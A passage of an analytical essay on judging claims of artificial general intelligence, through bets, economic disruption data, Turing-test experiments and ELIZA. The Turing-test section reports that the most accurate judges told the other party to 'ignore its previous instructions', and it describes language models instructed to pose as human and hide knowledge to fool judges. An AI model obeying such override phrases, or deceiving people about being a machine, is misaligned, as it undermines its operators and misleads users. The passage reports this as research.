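The written exams are no longer much of an obstacle. Leading models averaged above 90% on MMLU in 2024, and the SAT is far easier than the mathematics they now do. It is less certain that they could meet the other requirements. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make it plausible that a current model could learn Montezuma's Revenge quickly, but success at other games doesn't count toward the question. Building the model car requires a robot, and chatbots' exam scores don't measure whether a robot could do it.

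Some of the wording is also out of date. The Loebner Prize stopped running after 2019, so someone has to decide which other contest is similar enough to count. Language models train on a large part of the web, which contains many old SAT papers, and a developer would struggle to show that its model had seen fewer than ten. A system could easily have the mathematical ability and still fail that condition. The date on which either question resolves may therefore depend on who stages a test and how strictly the site applies its rules, and it isn't necessarily the date on which general intelligence appeared. Forecasters can still learn from such questions.

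### The Marcus-Brundage bet

At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent sceptic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was optimistic about AI progress. Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new film, follow its plot, know when to laugh and answer questions about the characters' motives.
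2. Read a new novel and answer similar questions, including about things the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
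7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same condition.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
10. Translate any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

A panel of judges decides the result. One side risks a $2,000 charitable donation and the other risks $20,000, so the person risking the larger sum would need to be about 91% confident of winning to expect to break even.

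The bet is still open and has a year left. The evidence is strongest for the tasks whose results are easiest to check. ARC-AGI-3 bears directly on the fourth task, although its games are much smaller than commercial ones. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) provides evidence on the tenth, describing how Astra formalised and verified a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. However, the bet requires a system that can handle arbitrary proofs, not just one. The solution may also count towards the ninth task if the judges accept mathematics as science. The Pulitzer and Oscar tasks depend almost entirely on the judges' taste.

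Some ordinary people or trained professionals could do seven of the ten tasks, but almost no one could do the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks. Since the threshold is eight, an AI that did only the other seven would still lose Brundage the bet. Most people would manage perhaps four of the ten, and a very good lawyer would manage only one more. Several of Marcus's readers objected on these grounds when the bet appeared. A system with roughly human-level general intelligence would probably fail, so a failure would be very weak evidence against AGI.

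A pass would be stronger evidence, but only if one system did all eight tasks, which the terms don't clearly require. One reader suggested that AlphaFold, a specialised program that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its developers a Nobel Prize, might satisfy the ninth task. A different program could translate proofs and a third could write legal briefs. Together they would show that AI as a field had become very capable, which is what Brundage was betting on, but no single system would have shown much generality. AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several have done. For example, an unreleased OpenAI model more capable than Astra found the Navier–Stokes solution.

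Another reader pointed out that a program might succeed by luck, producing one brief without invented cases after many attempts. The coding task requires the program to work "reliably", but the other tasks mostly leave the standard to the judges. Marcus told readers that the judges had broad discretion, which helps with unforeseen cases but makes the outcome harder to predict from the list.

### What a fair criterion needs

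Writing a criterion in advance prevents anyone from choosing the test after seeing the scores, but the criterion must also specify several things that these lists leave open.

A prediction that an AI system will do a list of tasks should name one system, including the model version, and require it to do every task on the list. It should state the harness, which made a large difference to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. It should name a judge who has no stake in the answer and specify what the judge may decide. It should set a deadline, because without one it can never be proved wrong. For tasks that vary in difficulty, it should give the number of attempts, the required success rate, and ordinary people's results on the same tasks.

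If a criterion names the exact questions in advance, developers can train on them. The criterion can avoid this by fixing the procedure and leaving the tasks to be chosen later. One of Marcus's readers proposed that an AI do all the work of an IT support team for a month without human help. That would be a demanding test, but a company could spend years building a system for IT support alone. The judge could instead wait until the developer has frozen its model and harness, then draw 20 jobs at random from a list of all occupations done at a computer. The system would get the training a new employee would get and work for a month in each job, and the employers would compare its work with that of recent hires without knowing which is which.

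The result would estimate the fraction that Nilsson wanted to measure. A system that did 18 of the 20 jobs acceptably could probably do between 70% and 97% of the occupations on the list. It would also be hard to attribute this result to narrow training, because the developer could not have known which jobs would be chosen. The trial would be slow and expensive, and employers would have to trust an untested system with real customers. Developers can run a benchmark in a few days, which is probably the main reason most claims about AI at work are still based on shorter and tidier tasks.

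## Economic disruption as a sign of general intelligence

Nobody has yet put one frozen AI system through a month in each of 20 randomly chosen jobs. People who want evidence from the world of work often turn instead to economic disruption, which means large changes in jobs, wages, firms or growth that a technology causes or gets the blame for. Their argument usually runs like this:

1. AI is displacing workers on a large scale.
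2. Only a generally intelligent system could do that.
3. Therefore, AI is generally intelligent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### How many workers AI has displaced

The most detailed evidence comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models.

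Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% a year earlier. The shortfall comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Older workers show no comparable gap.

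However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread displacement. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. They also don't claim that AI caused the gap among young workers, and part of the divergence was visible before ChatGPT. The difference in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed groups is 18 percentage points, but it shrinks to 9 after an adjustment for how many people in each occupation have degrees. Education may be the real explanation, or AI may be reducing employment in graduates' jobs because it is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

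Other studies have found different results. Eckhardt and Goldschlag used a government household survey and found that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations, according to a research review from Brookings, an American think tank. The survey is much smaller than ADP's data, so it provides little information about narrow age groups. Iscenko and Millet found that job postings did fall more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT, and fits the rise in interest rates better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so rates are unlikely to explain all of it.

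Layoff counts get more attention than payroll studies but are harder to interpret. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* points out that these are announced cuts, some of which may never have happened. The count also misses hiring freezes and jobs that employers left empty when someone quit, so the true number could be higher or lower.

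The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas keeps a separate count of job cuts that employers blame on AI. It recorded 38,579 in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI systems did not become less capable between May and October, when the count fell by 97%, which shows how much such figures depend on what companies choose to say.

Survey evidence suggests that AI has had a small effect on employment. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports on an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Among firms that use AI, 39% had expanded their workforce in the past year and 11% had reduced it. Among firms that don't use AI, 12% had reduced theirs. Only 9% of the firms that cut jobs said AI had played a major part. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls shrank slightly that month.

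The effect is larger in a few places, such as US call centres, where employment is 39% below its trend, according to Goldman. Earlier in 2026, the bank estimated that AI was reducing monthly job growth by about 25,000 where it replaced people and adding about 9,000 where it helped them (IBTimes UK, *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley*). The first premise is therefore plausible for call centres and some entry-level office jobs, but so far it is false for the economy as a whole.

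### How a single skill can remove an occupation

Suppose the losses do become large. The argument would still need its second premise, and the history of automation counts heavily against it.

Telephone operators once connected calls by hand, plugging a cord into the socket for the number the caller requested. Automatic exchanges did this with switches that responded to the caller's dial. Noahpinion's *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?* gives this as an example of a technology that simply replaced workers. An exchange couldn't take a message or calm an angry customer, but it could still replace operators because most of their job was connecting calls.

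The number of jobs a machine removes depends on how much of each job it can do. If 10,000 people in an occupation spend 90% of their time on one task, a machine that does that task cheaply leaves enough work for 1,000 of them, unless lower prices bring in more customers. Infobae's *El Nobel de Economía, Daron Acemoglu, no cree los empleados sean reemplazados* (2026) reports the economist's contrasting example of an X-ray technician. Software that processes the images removes only part of this job, because the technician also takes patients' histories, organises records and coordinates with other staff.

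The power loom shows that even the direction of a technology's effect on employment can be a misleading sign of what it can do. The loom took over the physical work of weaving, and handloom weavers lost their living, but mills needed people to run the new machines. An observer might have missed the disruption by looking only at total employment, or overestimated the loom's abilities by looking only at the handloom weavers.

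A machine can replace workers without matching their ability. One reader of Noahpinion's essay worried about AI that is 20% worse than a typical office worker and 90% cheaper. An employer would get eight times as much output for the same money (0.8 ÷ 0.1). Many employers would accept that trade, and the resulting job losses would be evidence of the AI's low price rather than of human-level ability.

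Defenders of the second premise might answer that the telephone exchange removed one occupation, whereas AI threatens hundreds. Job losses across that many occupations would be better evidence. But hundreds of occupations share a few tasks, such as drafting routine text, answering standard questions and writing simple code, and a system that did only those could cause losses in all of them. A thousand separate narrow systems could also cause losses that broad, as they could in Nilsson's employment test.

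Economists who forecast large job losses don't generally assume AGI. According to Insider.gr's *Ανησυχία στην αμερικανική αγορά εργασίας*, Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could displace 6% to 7% of American workers. He said the estimate left out the possible arrival of AGI, which he thought would cause much deeper disruption. Goldman has since raised its forecast to about 9% over a decade, or roughly 15 million people, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'*.

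People who have already lost jobs to AI also seem to be faring much as workers did in earlier waves of technological change, none of which involved a generally intelligent machine. Goldman found that workers whom AI had probably displaced since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other laid-off workers. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs* says that the bank considers this comparable to those earlier waves. The bank had to infer who had lost a job to AI from each worker's occupation and industry, because the survey it used had no question about this.

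### Disruption that comes from expectations

Expectations about AI can also disrupt the economy. A company that thinks an AI system will handle its customer service next year may stop hiring agents now. If the system then performs poorly, the company's payroll records for those months will still look the same as if it had worked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list anticipation among the reasons AI's effects are hard to isolate, even when researchers compare firms that use AI with firms that don't.

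Some companies may name AI as the reason for cuts they would have made anyway. Brookings notes that executives face constant questions about how they are using AI to save money, which gives them an incentive to exaggerate its effects. Blaming AI for layoffs is also less embarrassing for a chief executive than admitting that she hired too many people after the pandemic.

In late 2025 Ronnie Walker, a Goldman economist, examined what nearly all S&P 500 companies had told investors. Fortune (2025) reports that companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply than others. Across the economy, though, Walker found no relationship between exposure to AI and what happened to jobs. The companies that mentioned AI may have been replacing people with it, or they may have been shrinking already and wanted a good explanation.

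Investors are paying for data centres because they expect demand for AI to grow, and this spending also creates jobs. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to US data centres has risen 319,000 above trend since 2022. These jobs are evidence of investors' confidence, and most are probably temporary. The American Edge Project, cited in Fortune (2026), expects the boom to produce about 4.7 million temporary construction jobs and only 697,000 permanent ones.

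Falling enrolment in computer science degrees is a similar case. Students have to guess what programming jobs will be like when they graduate, and many have read that AI will do most of the work. Their choices will change the supply of programmers whether or not that prediction comes true. Layoffs, construction and enrolment may therefore all reflect the same widespread belief, rather than being three separate signs of AGI.

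### Why general intelligence might not disrupt the economy

A generally intelligent system could exist for years before its effects showed up in economic statistics. The standard comparison is with electricity. Edison built generating stations in 1881, but by 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

Noahpinion summarises the economist Paul David's explanation of why electric motors took decades to raise factory output. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long driveshaft, and the machines had to stand where the shaft could reach them. Owners who replaced the engine with one large electric motor saved little or nothing. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. This arrangement became common only in the 1920s. Someone who judged electric motors in 1900 by their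 effect on factory output would have badly underestimated them.

AI adoption is still at an early stage. Goldman estimates from a Census Bureau survey that 25% of American business establishments use AI. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives at US firms, found that adoption was widespread but shallow, with small net effects on employment in the near term.

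Slow adoption would be somewhat more surprising for AGI than it was for electricity. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but a generally intelligent system could help to plan its own adoption, write the software that connects it to a firm's records and train the staff. Adoption could still be slow, because managers have to trust the system, customers have to accept it, and some obstacles have nothing to do with intelligence.

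If the law requires a licensed doctor to sign every prescription, even an AI that prescribes perfectly will not replace the doctor. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* raises this problem for economic definitions of AGI and questions how anyone could measure a system's value if legal or ethical concerns slow its use.

**Cost.** Firms pay both to run a model and to fit it into their own systems. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a US Federal Reserve note, that the cost of fitting it in is hard to observe and often high. In a 2024 example quoted by Noahpinion, a Goldman analyst found that AI could update the historical data in the firm's company models faster than people could, but at six times the cost.

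AI that makes programmers more productive can increase the number of programmers if customers buy much more software when it gets cheaper. Boston University's *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don’t Bet on It Now* cites Greg Ip of the Wall Street Journal, who observed that employment in software, a supposedly vulnerable field, was at a record high.

People could keep their jobs even if AI did everything better than they do, as long as computing power was scarce. Suppose an hour of AI time is worth $500 in drug design and $60 in bookkeeping, while an hour of a person's time is worth $5 in drug design and $30 in bookkeeping. The AI is better at both, but its owner loses $440 for every hour it spends on bookkeeping instead of drug design, so it makes sense to leave the bookkeeping to people. Economists call this comparative advantage. If computing became so plentiful that the AI ran out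 of drug design to do, it would take over the bookkeeping too, or push bookkeepers' pay down.

### Small economic effects as evidence against AGI

Sceptics sometimes cite limited economic disruption as evidence that AI lacks general intelligence. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that benchmark scores have made AI look more general than it is. As evidence, they cite Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise US total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. They also cite a 2025 report in which only a minority of firms saw meaningful returns from AI, a finding they call "difficult to reconcile with claims of general intelligence".

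Acemoglu's figure can't serve as evidence of general intelligence, because it is a forecast that takes AI's abilities as an input. Inc. Russia describes how he reached it. He judged that by the end of the 2020s AI would be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks, which make up about 20% of work in the US economy. He expected firms to automate only a quarter of that within ten years, or about 5% of all work, based on how electricity and computers spread. He then essentially multiplied this 5% by an average cost saving of about 13%, which gives roughly 0.66%.

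A generally intelligent system could do far more than simple office tasks, so the 20% would be wrong. Citing the result as evidence against AGI is circular, because the small effect follows from assuming that AI lacks general intelligence. The other inputs are also disputable. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* notes that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and reached a very different forecast. Critics have also complained that Acemoglu's headline estimate leaves out gains from new kinds of work that AI might create.

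Acemoglu largely stands by his forecast. Inc. Russia reports that he still expects AI to take over about 5% of what people do within a decade and add about 1.5% to GDP, though he calls this a rough guess. He acknowledges that models have improved faster than he and other experts expected, but sees few applications that firms can adopt easily. This is awkward for Quattrociocchi and colleagues, because it means abilities can grow quickly while the economic effects stay small.

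Acemoglu does doubt that current AI is general, but on other grounds. In a July 2026 essay, published in Chinese by 虎嗅网 as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he argues that AI is still far from the reliability and generality needed to automate whole jobs. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he describes intelligence as "general-purpose and holistic" and suspects that AI companies may be building something brittle and distorted instead. Tests of ability can check these claims about the systems themselves more directly than productivity statistics can.

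Actual productivity data are also inconclusive. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and thinks the gains from AI are starting to appear. But The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that spending on AI infrastructure could explain much of the growth behind this figure, and that Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

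Federal Reserve researchers are more cautious than Brynjolfsson about crediting AI with recent productivity growth. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that a small set of industries accounts for most of the improvement since late 2022 and that AI adoption explains little of it. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think the recent rise mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI, and that most of AI's effect on jobs is probably still to come.

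The evidence about firms' returns is more relevant, but it mixes two kinds of disappointed firms. Some gave AI a fair trial and dropped it because it kept making mistakes, which is evidence about the system's abilities. Others bought licences and never changed how anyone worked, so their disappointment mostly reflects their own practices. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would have a stronger case if they could show that most of the disappointed firms were in the first group, and that firms still had the same experience with the models of late 2026.

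### Definitions based on economic value

The best defense of the disruption argument is that some people define AGI in economic terms. If AGI means a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, as it does in OpenAI's Charter, then the economy is a sensible place to look for evidence of it.

Disruption is better evidence under this definition, because employers would have a strong incentive to use a system that outperforms people. It still isn't proof, because a mediocre system can replace people if it is cheap enough. A system can also outperform people without replacing them.

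If AGI is defined by its effects, such as 10% annual growth in the world economy, then a system that causes those effects automatically counts as AGI. But calling it AGI then gives little information about its abilities.

Microsoft and OpenAI tried an economic test of this kind in a contract. Their partnership tied some of Microsoft's rights to whether OpenAI had reached AGI, so they needed a test that lawyers could apply. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the terms changed. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. That maximum was about $100 billion.

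Defining AGI by profits makes sense as a way to protect investors, since it let them collect their share before AGI could end Microsoft's rights. It is a poor test of general intelligence, because a narrow but very profitable program could pass it. A system with every human ability could also fail it if several rivals had equally good systems, because competition would push prices down towards running costs. The reported wording refers to the ability to generate profits, so the companies could have disagreed over whether a sales forecast was enough to meet the definition.

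The October 2025 agreement, which introduced the independent panel to verify AGI, also reduced how much depended on the panel's decision. According to OpenAI, Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and cover models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

Neither company published the definition the panel was supposed to use. In February 2026 they said only that the contractual definition was unchanged, so outsiders can't tell whether the profit criterion still applied. An expert panel would have been an improvement if it could judge the system's abilities, but much less of one if its task was to check a profit estimate.

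Under the April 2026 agreement, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on technological milestones and will continue through 2030, up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's announcement (2026) doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and The Decoder both conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

### Economic observations that would be stronger evidence

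Some economic events would be much harder to explain without general intelligence, most clearly if one unmodified system replaced workers in many unrelated occupations. As in the proposed trial of 20 random jobs, the model and harness would have to stay the same, with no more training than a new employee gets. The jobs should share few skills, as tax accounting, interpreting and ambulance dispatch do. Employers should still be happy with the system a year later, to rule out cases where firms dismiss people too early and then rehire them.

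New occupations would be another good test. In earlier waves of automation, people moved into new kinds of work, partly because the machines couldn't do them. If an existing AI system took over new jobs as quickly as firms invented them, before anyone had time to train it on examples, it would show the ability to learn that Chollet emphasises.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people's employment has fallen in occupations that rely on knowledge people can learn from books, while experienced workers have done well in occupations that depend on know-how from years of practice. A language model that had absorbed a great deal of text but learned poorly from experience could produce this pattern. A generally intelligent system might also produce it in its early years, if firms automated the easiest work first. Losses among experienced workers in jobs that depend on practical know-how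 would be stronger evidence of general intelligence, if researchers could trace them to AI.

Ordinary labour statistics can't show most of this, because they record job losses but not which system, if any, now does the work. Soto and colleagues recommend watching for lasting changes among workers exposed to AI and for a widening productivity gap between exposed industries and others. Those are good indicators of AI's economic importance, but a collection of narrow tools could produce both.

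The table uses invented probabilities to show how much the choice of observation matters. As in the earlier examples, the chance that the system has general intelligence starts at 20%. Each row describes something that might happen within three years of the system's release.

| Observation | Probability if general | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of general intelligence afterwards |
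| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies attribute 200,000 layoffs to AI | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Twenty specialised systems, including versions of this one, each replace workers in one occupation | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 27% |
| This system, unmodified, replaces workers in 20 unrelated occupations | 30% | 1% | 30 | 88% |
| It doesn't replace workers in 20 unrelated occupations | 70% | 99% | 0.71 | 15% |
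| Unemployment stays near 4% | 70% | 90% | 0.78 | 16% |

The layoffs barely change the probability that the system has general intelligence, because companies would probably blame AI for many job cuts whether or not it did. The third observation is strong evidence because a system without general intelligence would almost never produce it.

The absence of disruption is much weaker evidence. Three years is a short time for employers in 20 occupations to reorganise their work, so a general system would often fail to replace people that quickly. Absence would be stronger evidence if the system had been cheap, legal and widely available for 20 years. A general system might then have only a 10% chance of not having replaced workers in 20 occupations. If the chance for other systems were still 99%, seeing no such replacement would lower the probability of general intelligence from 20% to about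 2%.

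## Passing as human and emotional attachment as signs of general intelligence

Layoffs show how employers react to AI, which may have little to do with what it can do. Two other popular signs of general intelligence depend on how people react when they talk to a machine. They may mistake it for a person, or they may become emotionally attached to it, which means feeling a lasting bond with it, whatever the machine is like. The evidence about mistaken identity is clearer because researchers can study it in controlled experiments.

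### Turing's imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts with a game for three people. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman and has to work out from their typed answers which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing replaced "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version that most researchers use today, a judge has to tell a machine from a person.

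The judge can ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The imagined respondent declines to write the sonnet, thinks about the sum for half a minute and gives an answer that is 100 too low. Such a mistake might help a machine pass as human, because instant, perfect arithmetic would reveal that it is a machine.

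Turing predicted that in about the year 2000, average judges would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this forecast was separate from the standard for passing.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the results of 1,023 games played with modern language models. Jones and Bergen first reported these results in 2025. Each judge saw a split screen with two text conversations, one with a person and one with an AI system. Both tried to seem human, and the judge had five minutes to decide which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited through a website that pays research participants. They took turns as the judge and as the person being judged.

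The language models received one of two sets of instructions. The minimal version told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and gave it some recent news and details of the game. The persona version also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, some judges faced ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

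A system passes if judges can't reliably identify the AI more than half the time, the rate expected from random guessing. In a later study with 205 people and 396 games, every conversation lasted 15 minutes. The study used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then.

| System | Instructions | Length of game | How often judges picked it as the human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
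| Llama 3.1 | Persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | Minimal | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | Persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 15 minutes | 17% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 convinced judges that it was human far more often than the real people did. This can happen because judges can only compare each conversation with their own ideas of how people and machines talk, and some people don't fit those ideas well. According to *Who are you?*, real people convinced judges only 66% of the time in an earlier experiment. Jones and Bergen suggest that their human participants might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play a slangy 19-year-old.

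### What judges pay attention to

In 61% of the five-minute games, judges made small talk about things like the other party's day or job. In half of them, judges asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned writing style (27%) and how the conversation flowed (23%).

One of the judges' more reliable reasons for picking someone as the human was that they didn't know something any AI should know, so a very knowledgeable machine has to hide some of its knowledge to pass. Some judges picked ELIZA because it seemed rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI, and not necessarily because its intelligence impressed them.

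The judges who typed nonsense, or told the other party to ignore its previous instructions, were right most often, but few judges did either. Shieber's argument that a judge could expose a memorised table of answers in a few minutes depends on the judge asking unpredictable questions. Most of the judges asked questions that strangers often ask each other, and a model's training data contains many answers to them.

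ELIZA's results also suggest that Turing's forecast was easy to meet. The paid online judges picked ELIZA as the human in 27% of five-minute games, so they were right about 73% of the time. That puts a program from the 1960s within a few points of what Turing expected from the computers of 2000.

### How much a pass shows

A pass shows that a system can hold a short, ordinary conversation without being identified as a machine. Earlier programs mostly couldn't, so this is an achievement. But passing doesn't distinguish generally intelligent systems from others very well, because the instructions affected scores more than the choice of system did. GPT-4.5 with minimal instructions scored 13 percentage points higher than ELIZA, a gap that was not statistically significant among either the students or the online workers. Telling the same model to adopt a persona raised its score by another 37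 points.

Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a persona doesn't undermine the result, because every AI system needs some instructions and a developer could train the same behaviour into a model. They also note that a machine can't win just by avoiding obvious mistakes, because it has to seem more human than the real person in the other window. These are good reasons to accept that the models passed, but a judgement about general intelligence should also consider who worked out how to convince the judges. The researchers chose the persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models, so they supplied part of the solution, much as a harness can. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen doubts that the models are as good at figuring out what would make them seem human as they are at doing it.

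A demanding judge would make the test more informative. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation", in which the judge takes the replies at face value, and "aggressive probing", in which a judge who knows AI well searches for weaknesses. Rapaport thinks it makes more sense to ask whether a system has consistently passed many such tests with many judges than whether it has passed "the" Turing test. Jones and Bergen's judges knew that one party was a machine, but they had no special training and mostly kept the conversation friendly.

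Failing to pass as human can also be uninformative, because a system that speaks with an odd rhythm may be just as intelligent as one that types. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken conversation and found that human judges could tell people from machines with about 73% accuracy. Turing had the players type so that their voices wouldn't influence the result.

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) had language models imitate one another in 2,160 trials, and the resulting ranking broadly matched rankings from ordinary benchmarks. This suggests that more capable models are better at copying another system's behavior. But a ranking can't show whether any of the models has general intelligence, and tests in which systems imitate humans don't always rank them sensibly. With minimal instructions, GPT-4o did slightly worse than ELIZA at passing as human, although GPT-4o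 could write working programs and ELIZA could do little more than rearrange sentences.

Passing as human would have been much better evidence of general intelligence in 1950, when nobody knew how to build a machine that could chat without also giving it most other human abilities. *RogueAI* (2026) argues that fluent, relevant text is now too common to be a strong sign of the thinking behind it, and reports that few researchers regard a pass as robust evidence of intelligence. The likelihood ratio has fallen because systems without general intelligence have become much more likely to pass, not because general systems have become less likely to.

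### Andrew Ng's version

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposed keeping the human judge from Turing's test but having the judge assess an AI's work rather than its ability to pass as human. He complained that programs in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, had to fake typing errors to fool people.

In what he calls the Turing-AGI Test, the judge designs several days of work for either an AI system or a skilled professional. Each gets a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. The judge might train them as call-centre operators and give them feedback as they take calls. An AI system passes if it does the work as well as the professional.

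The judge doesn't reveal the task in advance. The system also has to learn a job and remember what it learned for several days, which neither Turing's game nor ARC-AGI-3 requires. The proposal is therefore similar to the trial of 20 randomly chosen jobs, but Ng doesn't say how many jobs or judges the test needs. If the only job were in a call centre, a narrow system built to handle calls might pass.

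Ng expected that current systems might all fail, and thought this would be useful. He worried that companies were announcing AGI by low standards, misleading students choosing what to study and executives deciding where to invest.

### What Weizenbaum saw with ELIZA

The MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist who encourages patients to keep talking. The program looks for certain words in each sentence and replies with a stock phrase or a reworded part of the sentence. In a published conversation, a woman types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here," and ELIZA replies "Your boyfriend made you come here." When she mentions her mother, it asks about her family.

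Weizenbaum was surprised by how quickly people became emotionally involved with ELIZA. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) collects his accounts of the most famous case. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences and asked him to leave the room. He later wrote that even brief use of a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

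The secretary's request for privacy suggests that she was typing something personal, but it doesn't show that she was deluded about what ELIZA was. Someone writing in a diary might also ask for privacy without believing that the diary understands her. Other users did seem to be mistaken. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes Weizenbaum's 1966 remark that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

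These reactions gave rise to the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to read understanding into simple programs. The sociologist Sherry Turkle observed that people project their own complexity onto a program after very little interaction with it. This belief often accompanies emotional involvement, but the secretary's case suggests that people can become emotionally involved without believing that the program understands.

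### Bonds with toys, companions and assistants

People form bonds with machines much simpler than ELIZA. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat et al., 2025) mentions talking dolls, the Tamagotchi, the robot dog AIBO and the robot seal Paro among the objects that have met people's social and emotional needs. A Tamagotchi is a toy with a small screen showing a cartoon pet, which its owner feeds and cleans up after by pressing buttons. When the pet dies and a child grieves, nobody takes the grief as evidence that the toy was intelligent.

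Companion apps attracted users well before today's language models existed. Replika, which lets people design a friend or romantic partner to chat with, launched in 2017 and had 2 million users by early 2018, nearly five years before ChatGPT. By August 2024 it had over 30 million. *Processed Empathy* (O'Driscoll and Dechant) cites a 2025 report that a third of teenagers use AI companions for social interaction and relationships.

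In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it introduced GPT-5. So many users complained that the company temporarily brought the old model back, and it also worked on making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". GPT-5 was the more capable model, so if people grew more attached to more intelligent models, users attached to GPT-4o should have welcomed the replacement. They seem to have missed the older model's manner, though some of the complaints may have come from people who didn't want to change how they worked.

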